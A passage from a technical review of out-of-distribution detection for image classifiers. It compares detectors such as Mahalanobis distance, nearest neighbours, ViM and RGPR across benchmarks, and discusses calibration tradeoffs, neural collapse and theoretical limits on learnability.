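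Relative Mahalanobis distance fixes this because style contributes equally to both distances and cancels, leaving only differences that help tell the classes apart. In the example, the relative distance also makes the digit undetectable. This tradeoff is less clear on real images. On CIFAR-100, the relative version raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.587 to 0.802 on near sets and from 0.694 to 0.829 on far sets.

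Both versions behave similarly as features are scaled toward infinity. If we multiply the digit's features by 10, its squared Mahalanobis distance becomes 10,729 and its relative distance becomes 639, so both detectors now reject it. The relative distance keeps growing with the square of the scale in almost every direction. Despite this similarity, the two detectors' near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-100 differ by more than 0.2.

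The nearest-neighbour detector rescales every feature vector to length 1, so its score depends only on the vector's direction. As an input moves out along a ray, that direction eventually becomes nearly constant, and the score settles at a fixed value. If the direction is close to those of some training images, the detector accepts the input at any distance. It still had the second-highest far AUROC on CIFAR-100, so a detector can do well on far benchmarks with no protection against scaled inputs.

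Logit-based detectors also confuse new objects with known objects that are hard to classify. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by splitting the known images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. Averaged over 56 networks and four kinds of OOD data, confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. For nearest neighbours, the AUROC fell only from 0.891 to 0.840.

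### Plankton and medical images

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 detectors on underwater photographs from Daya Bay in China. The classifiers learned 54 categories. The near set contained 26 other kinds of plankton, and one far set contained 12 categories of bubbles, particles and similar clutter. A second far set combined seven ordinary image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images a plankton camera would never record.

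The table gives AUROC, with ranks among the 22 detectors in brackets. Energy is a score computed from all the logits, and Residual is the part of ViM that uses features alone.

| Detector | Unfamiliar plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | Ordinary images (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.944 (10) | 0.935 (8) | 0.876 (16) |
| Energy | 0.947 (7) | 0.875 (19) | 0.941 (11) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.949 (5) | 0.952 (4) | 0.981 (5) |
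| Mahalanobis | 0.934 (15) | 0.967 (2) | 1.000 (1) |
| Residual | 0.905 (18) | 0.957 (3) | 1.000 (2) |
| ViM | 0.963 (1) | 0.976 (1) | 1.000 (2) |

Mahalanobis distance ranked first on ordinary images and fifteenth on unfamiliar plankton. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known plankton, it accepted none of the ordinary images but 45% of the unfamiliar plankton. Confidence accepted 47% of the ordinary images and 35% of the unfamiliar plankton. Images unrelated to the sea therefore fooled the classifier more often than new species did, which is the failure that defenders of far-away guarantees worry about. However, the bubbles are the only far images that this camera would photograph in use, and confidence did almost as well on them as on unfamiliar plankton.

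Sixteen of the 22 detectors had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar plankton (the near set) than on bubbles and particles (the far set), although Han and colleagues expected the near set to be harder. This count needs some caution because they reported each detector's result on the best of up to nine network architectures, chosen separately for the near and far tests. The Energy detector, for instance, used a transformer for the far tests and a convolutional network for the near test.

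Only five detectors used the same architecture in both the near and far tests. Mahalanobis distance and Residual did clearly worse on unfamiliar plankton (near) than on bubbles (far), by 0.033 and 0.052. The other three did slightly better on the plankton, by 0.003 to 0.015. So differences in architecture do not explain why feature-distance detectors do worse on near data, but they may partly explain why the other detectors do better on it.

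ViM's success supports the view that one detector can handle both kinds of shift. ViM adds logits to Residual, which raised AUROC on unfamiliar plankton from 0.905 to 0.963 with the same architecture and did not reduce performance on ordinary images. But ViM ranked only fourteenth on both near-OOD groups in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so its balance between features and logits does not suit every problem.

Like PreLoad, ViM gives an imaginary class its own logit. But ViM's extra logit and the ordinary logits all grow in proportion to the features, so which is largest for a scaled input depends on their slopes. This is not the case with PreLoad, whose extra logit is squared.

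Detectors rank differently again on medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues with 14 medical datasets and 24 detectors. Methods that worked on ordinary photographs often failed on these datasets, and detectors based on features usually did better than those based on class probabilities. ViM and Residual were inconsistent. The suggested explanation is that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which favours detectors that use the features directly. Changes in appearance were also easier to detect than new classes.

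### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the geometry of a network's features to predict which detectors would do well. They trained a VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes. They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the same data. They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by CLIP distance.

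The study uses measures of how many wrong answers a system would give as it accepts more inputs, rather than AUROC, and counts every answer on an OOD image as wrong. Because the values are hard to compare between test sets, the study ranks detectors within each set and identifies groups whose ranks do not differ significantly from the best.

On the VGG-13, Energy and the largest logit were regularly in the leading group for near shifts. For mid and far shifts, especially with many classes, the leading detectors were more often based on geometry. One of these, fDBD, measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. Another, CTM, compares the direction of the features with the average direction of each class, so, like the nearest-neighbour detector, it can accept an input at any scale. A third detector, NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with a score from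 the logits, did well on both near and far sets.

The proposed explanation is neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. Each class's features shrink towards their average, and the last layer's weights for each class line up with that average. The class averages also spread out at equal angles around the overall average, and with $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$.

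This makes the 200 class averages of TinyImageNet almost perpendicular. A known image has a cosine close to 1 with its own class average, while an unfamiliar image halfway between two averages has a cosine of only about 0.71 with either, so CTM can tell them apart. The VGG-13 trained on TinyImageNet was close to this state, and CTM and NNGuide did well on it. On CIFAR-100, the weights were less well aligned with the class averages, so the distance to a decision boundary gave extra information and fDBD was also among the best methods. On CIFAR-10, the correct logit was much larger than the others, which helps Energy and the largest logit.

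The transformer had collapsed less, and different detectors performed best on it at all three distances. One, GradNorm, measures how strongly an image would change the network's weights in a training step. The other measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed description.

This account fits the rankings, but the study doesn't isolate neural collapse as the cause. The two networks differ in architecture, and only the transformer was pretrained on other images, some of which may have shown objects that were meant to be unfamiliar. A stronger test would train the same network to different degrees of collapse and check whether the top-ranked detectors change as predicted.

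Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the predictions, in this case over 50 runs. Researchers often treat it as an approximate Bayesian method, so it is the closest method in these benchmarks to last-layer Laplace. For the TinyImageNet classifiers, it improved the best score on all eight OOD sets. The error measure fell by 1.9% to 3.3% on the near sets and by 1.2% on SVHN, the far set. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, it made the best score slightly worse on seven of the eight sets. Whether dropout helped depended more on the training data than on whether the shift was near or far.

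### The same detectors on 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in training procedure. The procedures included training with distorted images, with adversarial examples, and with modern recipes for higher accuracy. They took the near and far sets from *OpenOOD v1.5* and added an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, and a "synthetic" group of the unit tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues had built.

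They then divided the variation in AUROC among the possible causes:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.2% |
| Fit between network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Fit between detector and kind of data | 5.3% |
| Fit between network and kind of data | 3.4% |
| Fit between all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

Consistent differences between detectors explain only 7.1% of the variation. Changes in their relative performance between kinds of data explain another 5.3%, or 14% including changes that also depend on the network. The 5.3% and 14% would both be close to zero if a detector's advantage on far data carried over unchanged to near data. But some of this variation may come from changes in the size of the gaps between detectors, not in their ranking.

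When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near sets, the share explained by the kind of data fell from 34% to about 7%. This means that plants, digits and synthetic images were similarly difficult on average, while near images differed from them in difficulty. But according to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, scores often varied most between networks on the extreme and synthetic sets, which are supposed to be easy. A detector that seemed stable on near data could become unreliable on these simple images, and vice versa.

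One possible reason is that the final layers discard details that would identify a very simple image. GRAM, a detector that also uses earlier layers, was notably steady on the extreme and synthetic sets. Its average rank of 6.5 was among the best of the 21 detectors, although in *OpenOOD v1.5* it ranked sixteenth of 19 on both the near and far ImageNet sets. The wider range of networks and test sets may explain part of the change, but Krumpl and colleagues also used a different implementation of GRAM, which follows its inventors' description, and a detector's rank can depend on how it is programmed.

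The study also weakens the advice to improve near detection by making the classifier more accurate. That advice rests partly on the strong correlation between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found in 2021. Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), those with higher accuracy tended to have higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.891 for the standard network. AUROC rose and then fell with accuracy on all four kinds of OOD data. AugMix is an exception, since it slightly improved both accuracy and detection.

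The training recipe for the most accurate network mixes images and discourages very confident answers, among other changes. It shrinks the network's feature vectors to about a third of their usual length and brings far more individual features close to zero. This severely weakens detectors tuned to the standard network's features. For ReAct, which caps unusually large features, the FPR@95 on iNaturalist plants rose from 17% with the standard network to 89% with the most accurate one. Detectors based on distances or on more general statistics of the features were less affected.

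These measurements also bear on whether unfamiliar images produce large enough features to trigger PreLoad's squared logit. In the standard ResNet-50, the plant photographs produced lower average activations than familiar images did, but the activations varied more from unit to unit. This variation can increase the sum of the squared features even when the average falls. For example, four features of 1 have an average of 1 and squares that add up to 4. If three of them fall to 0.2 and the fourth rises to 2.4, the average drops to 0.75 but the squares add up to 5.9. A squared logit with equal weights would respond to an image with those features, although it would miss one whose features were all slightly smaller than usual.

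## The cost of raising uncertainty close to the data

Far from the training data, a fix can lower confidence without affecting familiar inputs, because none lie there. Close to the data, familiar and unfamiliar images lie side by side, so raising uncertainty about one usually raises it about the other. RGPR avoids this problem by doing almost nothing near the data. Moving its effect inwards would tend to make the model less certain about familiar images too.

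### Why RGPR has to be weak near the data

RGPR adds a random function, drawn from a Gaussian process, to each logit, with a variance that grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues need this variance to be tiny at the training images, both to keep good predictions intact and because RGPR skips the usual step of fitting the Gaussian process to the training data. Fitting would remove most of the uncertainty wherever there are examples, but exact fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. RGPR instead uses the unfitted variance everywhere, which is a good approximation only if that variance is already negligible near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues' lemma gives it as order $\delta^3$ there (strictly $\delta^{1.5}$).

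The unfitted variance depends on how far an image is from the centre of the data, not on where the individual training images are. A fitted process could in principle have low variance at each training image and higher variance in between. But fitting doesn't guarantee better detection. Kristiadi and colleagues also fitted a process with the same kernel on top of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the combination's AUROC on CIFAR-100 objects was 0.863, compared with 0.873 for the network alone.

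Increasing a layer's variance doesn't solve the problem either, because its scale $\sigma^2$ multiplies every image's variance equally. If a new object's standardised features are all 1.26 times as large as a familiar object's, the new object gets twice the variance (1.26 cubed is about 2) whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. The table shows the effect on a two-class network whose logit gap starts at 4 for the familiar object and 3 for the new one. It lists the variance added to the gap and the confidence calculated with the probit formula.

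| Variance, familiar object | Variance, new object | Confidence, familiar object | Confidence, new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Lowering the network's confidence on the new object to 0.58 also lowers its confidence on the familiar one to 0.65. If the network is right about 98% of such familiar objects, it is now underconfident on them by 33 percentage points. Detection doesn't improve, because the familiar object already had the higher confidence. It would improve if both objects had started with a gap of 4, because variances of 10 and 20 would give them different confidences (0.86 and 0.79).

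Adding more layers, each with its own scale, adds flexibility but doesn't remove the limit, because the combined ratio can never exceed the largest ratio in any single layer. RGPR therefore works near the data only if some layer already separates new kinds of input from the training data, as the last hidden layer did for Japanese characters shown to a digit classifier.

### What tuning on outliers did to calibration

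According to Kristiadi and colleagues, tuning RGPR's scales on outliers, either smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs, improves detection but worsens calibration on ordinary test images. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) from their experiments.

| Training data | Last-layer Laplace | RGPR, held-out images | RGPR, with noise | RGPR, with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.0% | 15.8% | 19.6% | 15.8% |
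| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| SVHN | 12.9% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

These numbers can't all be ECE as usually defined. With the usual weighting, ECE is at most the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100%. The standard CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 5.7% and an average confidence of 97.0%, so its ECE could be at most 8.7%. The published value is 13.9%. The calculation may have given sparsely filled bins too much weight.

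Tuning with noise still makes the classifier too unsure about familiar objects, as the difference between accuracy and average confidence also shows. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace was underconfident by 0.9 points, RGPR tuned on held-out images by 1.3, and RGPR tuned with noise by 8.4. On CIFAR-100, RGPR tuned with noise was underconfident by 13.8 points. Even after tuning with noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier was much too sure about CIFAR-100 objects, with a confidence of 55.6% when the ideal is 10%.

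On CIFAR-10, using ImageNet photographs as outliers worsened both ECE and detection, raising the average FPR@95 to 39.5%. The paper's main text reports that these outliers worsen ECE but improve detection further. One possible reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that ImageNet contains dogs, airliners, trucks and ships, which also belong to CIFAR-10 classes. Unless someone removes those images, the tuning penalises the classifier for recognising them. This can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet also shares many classes with CIFAR-100, where detection improved.

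### Whether detection has to cost calibration

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that other methods face the same conflict as RGPR, since training on outliers also worsened calibration in their 2020 experiments. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 13.1% for a standard network to 15.8% with either ACET or Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raised it from 8.1% to 25.0%.

Rashid and colleagues got a different result for Outlier Exposure in 2024:

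| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.6% | 13.3% | 94.9% | 77.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 6.1% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 77.1% |
| None class | 15.2% | 8.6% | 92.8% | 73.6% |
| PreLoad | 11.9% | 9.8% | 93.5% | 71.9% |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | 8.1% | 11.1% | 94.5% | 76.8% |

Here Outlier Exposure improved calibration on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The ECE values may have the same flaw as the earlier ones. For instance, the standard MNIST network has 99.5% accuracy and an ECE of 7.1%. That combination would require average confidence below about 93.4%, which is unusually low for a digit classifier. But the flaw alone doesn't explain why Outlier Exposure hurt in one study and helped in the other.

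Deep ensembles are a better counterexample because they improved both measures in the same experiments in which RGPR improved one and worsened the other. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had an ECE of 2.8%, as low as last-layer Laplace's, and the best AUROC on CIFAR-100 objects. Its members disagree more about some images than others, so it can lower confidence on new objects without lowering it everywhere. However, training and running several networks takes more computation.

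PreLoad and the None class more clearly reduce accuracy. Training with PreLoad from scratch lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier avoided most of that loss but made near detection somewhat worse. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network accepted 35.9% of CIFAR-100 objects, compared with 27.3% for the one trained from scratch.

### The right confidence for fog and for a new object

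A classifier should spread its probability evenly when given an object from a new class, because every answer is wrong. If it is given a ship in fog, and ships are a class it was trained on, its confidence should match the share of such ships it classifies correctly, which might be 95% in light fog and 40% in thick fog. Lowering confidence on everything unusual can therefore leave the classifier underconfident on ships in fog.

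In Kristiadi and colleagues' RGPR experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy averaged about 74% over all corruptions. Average confidence was 80.0% for last-layer Laplace and 71.7% for RGPR tuned with noise, which is closer to the accuracy. But RGPR had a higher ECE, at 9.5% compared with 8.0%. This is probably because RGPR was underconfident on mild corruptions, as it was on clean photographs, and overconfident on severe ones, so the two errors partly cancelled in its average confidence.

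Even an ideal model can't assign the right confidence to both familiar and new objects if it can't tell them apart. For example, half of the hazy images that reach a ten-class classifier might show familiar objects, which it names correctly 74% of the time, and half might show new ones. Minimizing the Outlier Exposure loss would then give a confidence of 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.42, which is 32 points too low for the familiar objects and 32 too high for the new ones. If only a tenth of the hazy images showed new objects, the confidence would be 0.68. The best single value thus depends on how common new objects are, which nobody knows in advance.

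Two separate outputs work better. One estimates whether the input belongs to a known class, and the other estimates which known class it is, assuming it belongs to one. A classifier with a None class already provides both. If it gives an image of a ship in fog probabilities of 0.54 for "ship", 0.06 for the other known classes combined and 0.40 for "None", then the probability of "ship" among the known classes is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. A user who reads only the 0.54 will underestimate the classifier's confidence in the label.

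This doesn't help if the first output flags a foggy photograph of a known class as novel. Rashid and colleagues found that as CIFAR-10 photographs became more corrupted, calibration worsened most for the standard network, and next most for the None class and energy fine-tuning. One explanation for the None class's result, which they take from *Being a Bit Frequentist*, is that corrupted photographs can resemble the training outliers, so the None class takes probability away from the correct label. Dividing each known class's probability by the total for the known classes would restore the correct label's probability, but a detector that thresholds the None class's probability would still reject the photograph.

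### When detection is possible in theory

A better method might remove these drawbacks, unless they reflect a more basic limit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers allows as the number of examples grows. It must do so at the same rate for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and for any share of OOD inputs at deployment.

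Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible under mild conditions. A handwritten circle, for example, can be the digit 0 or the letter O. Suppose circles make up 10% of the digits and 50% of the OOD images. If a tenth of the inputs in use are OOD, 9% of all inputs are circles that are digits and 5% are circles that are letters, so accepting circles is better. If half are OOD, the figures are 5% and 25%, so rejecting circles is better. The training digits are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them doesn't help determine which case applies.

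AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but the best ranking still depends on what those inputs are. It puts circles last if the OOD images are all the letter O, and vertical strokes last if they are all a lower-case L. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn both rankings from the digits alone.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. For fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture can learn to detect every non-overlapping OOD distribution if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are $256^{3072}$ (about $10^{7398}$) possible CIFAR-sized images. But with a single known class, the networks must also be able to represent almost every way of sorting these images into "accept" and "reject". Nobody could build a network that comes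 close to this, so the theorem gives no practical assurance.

For far shifts, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. With enough training examples, almost every new ID input has one within $\tau$, while no OOD input does. Unlike the asymptotic guarantees, this result covers valid images, but it can require too much data. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically almost as far apart in pixels as a photograph and random noise, so 50,000 training images don't cover the space of photographs closely enough. Measuring distance between network features could reduce the data needed, but the features must then keep familiar and new classes more than $\tau$ apart, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

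*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition so that the amount of data needed may differ from one distribution to another. Detection still isn't always learnable when the distributions don't overlap, but the paper gives working algorithms under either of two additional conditions:

- **Smooth densities.** All the ID distributions, or all the OOD ones, have a density that changes gradually (Hölder continuity). A smooth ID density has to fade to zero at the edge of its region, so a detector with a slightly tight boundary rejects few familiar inputs.
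- **A convex ID region.** Every mixture of two possible ID inputs is also a possible ID input.

Photographs clearly fail the convexity condition in pixel space. Averaging an image of a truck with an image of a ship produces a double exposure, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Smoothness is harder to check because a finite set of images doesn't determine how the density behaves between them. If photographs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, as many researchers believe, they have no ordinary density in that space.

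The impossibility theorems rule out a single algorithm that is close to optimal for all the distributions they cover, but a particular detector may still succeed on a particular test. It is unclear whether CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap in the required sense, since a sharp photograph of a bottle isn't also a photograph of a truck. Fang and colleagues say that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

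### Classes held out from the same dataset

New classes can be hard to detect even without such overlap, if the network has discarded the features that distinguish them. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) studies this for detectors that train without class labels. These detectors learn from a substitute task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

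Their theorem splits an input into two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task depends only on $x_1$ and the class label only on $x_2$. If training keeps exactly the information the task needs, the network's features $z$ satisfy $I(x_2; z) = 0$, meaning they contain no information about $x_2$. Choosing which classes count as ID changes the distribution of $x_2$ but not that of $x_1$, so it doesn't change what the network learns. The features then have the same distribution for known and new classes, and every score computed from them has an AUROC of 0.5. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

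To test for it, they train on a random 75% of a dataset's classes and use the other 25% as OOD data. They call the held-out classes "adjacent" OOD because their images can share almost everything with the training images except the label. In facial expression data, even the same person can appear in both the training and held-out classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over three splits. SimCLR learns to give two altered copies of an image similar features. Here, SimCLR and the rotation method both use nearest-neighbour distance. The diffusion method fills in masked parts of an image and measures how well the result matches the original.

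| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| SimCLR | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| Rotation | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |
| Diffusion | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | – | – |

A detector that is almost perfect on far shifts can be nearly useless on near ones. SimCLR was close to chance on the near shifts for expressions and cars, but its AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.998 when CIFAR-10 photographs served as the OOD data for the same three kinds of training images.

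The theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly in these experiments. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to discard everything its task doesn't need, and a car's model isn't independent of the shapes that SimCLR uses to match two copies of a picture. The decent results on CIFAR-10 show that unlabelled training can keep information about classes. The poor result on cars may also have a simpler cause, since there are only about 40 training pictures of each car model, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

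Training with labels improves the results, but the classifier still accepted 88% of the held-out expressions, 89% of the held-out cars and 81% of the held-out dishes at the usual 95% threshold. It learns the features that separate its own classes, and these may not distinguish a new class from them.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a finite random sample can miss a class, and they claim this shows that nearly every real system risks meeting such data. But the risk can be tiny. With ten equally common classes and 100 random examples, the chance of missing at least one class is about 0.03%. They make a stronger, practical argument that a dataset of diseases collected today can't include diseases that don't exist yet, and that a scan of a patient with a new disease may look much like the scans in the training set.

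### Outliers and pretraining as extra information

The learnability theorems of Fang and colleagues assume that training includes no OOD examples, so auxiliary outliers can provide an estimate the ID data lack of which unusual inputs to expect. The estimate is good only if the outliers resemble the inputs that later cause trouble. In the 2024 tests by Rashid and colleagues, for example, a None class trained on web images greatly improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of CIFAR-100 objects. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to detect CIFAR-10 objects, the same images raised AUROC only from 0.774 to 0.808. CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, which look much like the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10, and random web images may contain too few examples of such fine distinctions.

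For a held-out car model, useful outliers would be pictures of other car models missing from the training list. Someone would have to collect these and check that none belongs to a known class, which starts to resemble labelling more classes. Outliers can also help estimate how often a circle is the letter O, but they don't remove true overlap, because two identical circles still can't be told apart.

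Pretraining on a large collection of images and captions may teach a network to tell apart classes that the smaller training set never contrasts. Yang and colleagues tested CLIPN, a variant of CLIP that also learns to recognise when a caption doesn't fit an image. It needs only the names of the known classes. Of the three ways they tried of computing its score, the best for cars and dishes had an AUROC of 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on dishes, both higher than for the classifier trained with labels. On facial expressions, the same score had an AUROC of 0.442, and the best of the three reached only 0.587.

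Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions used in pretraining. Many captions name a dish or a car's make and model, and their pictures are much like those in the test. Captions with the word "angry" often belong to pictures without a human face, such as one of a fist. CLIPN therefore did well on classes that it had probably already seen in pretraining and that were missing only from the list of known names. This is still useful for an engineer whose classifier covers some of the cars on the road, but it is little evidence of how CLIPN would handle a car model that came out after the pretraining images were collected.
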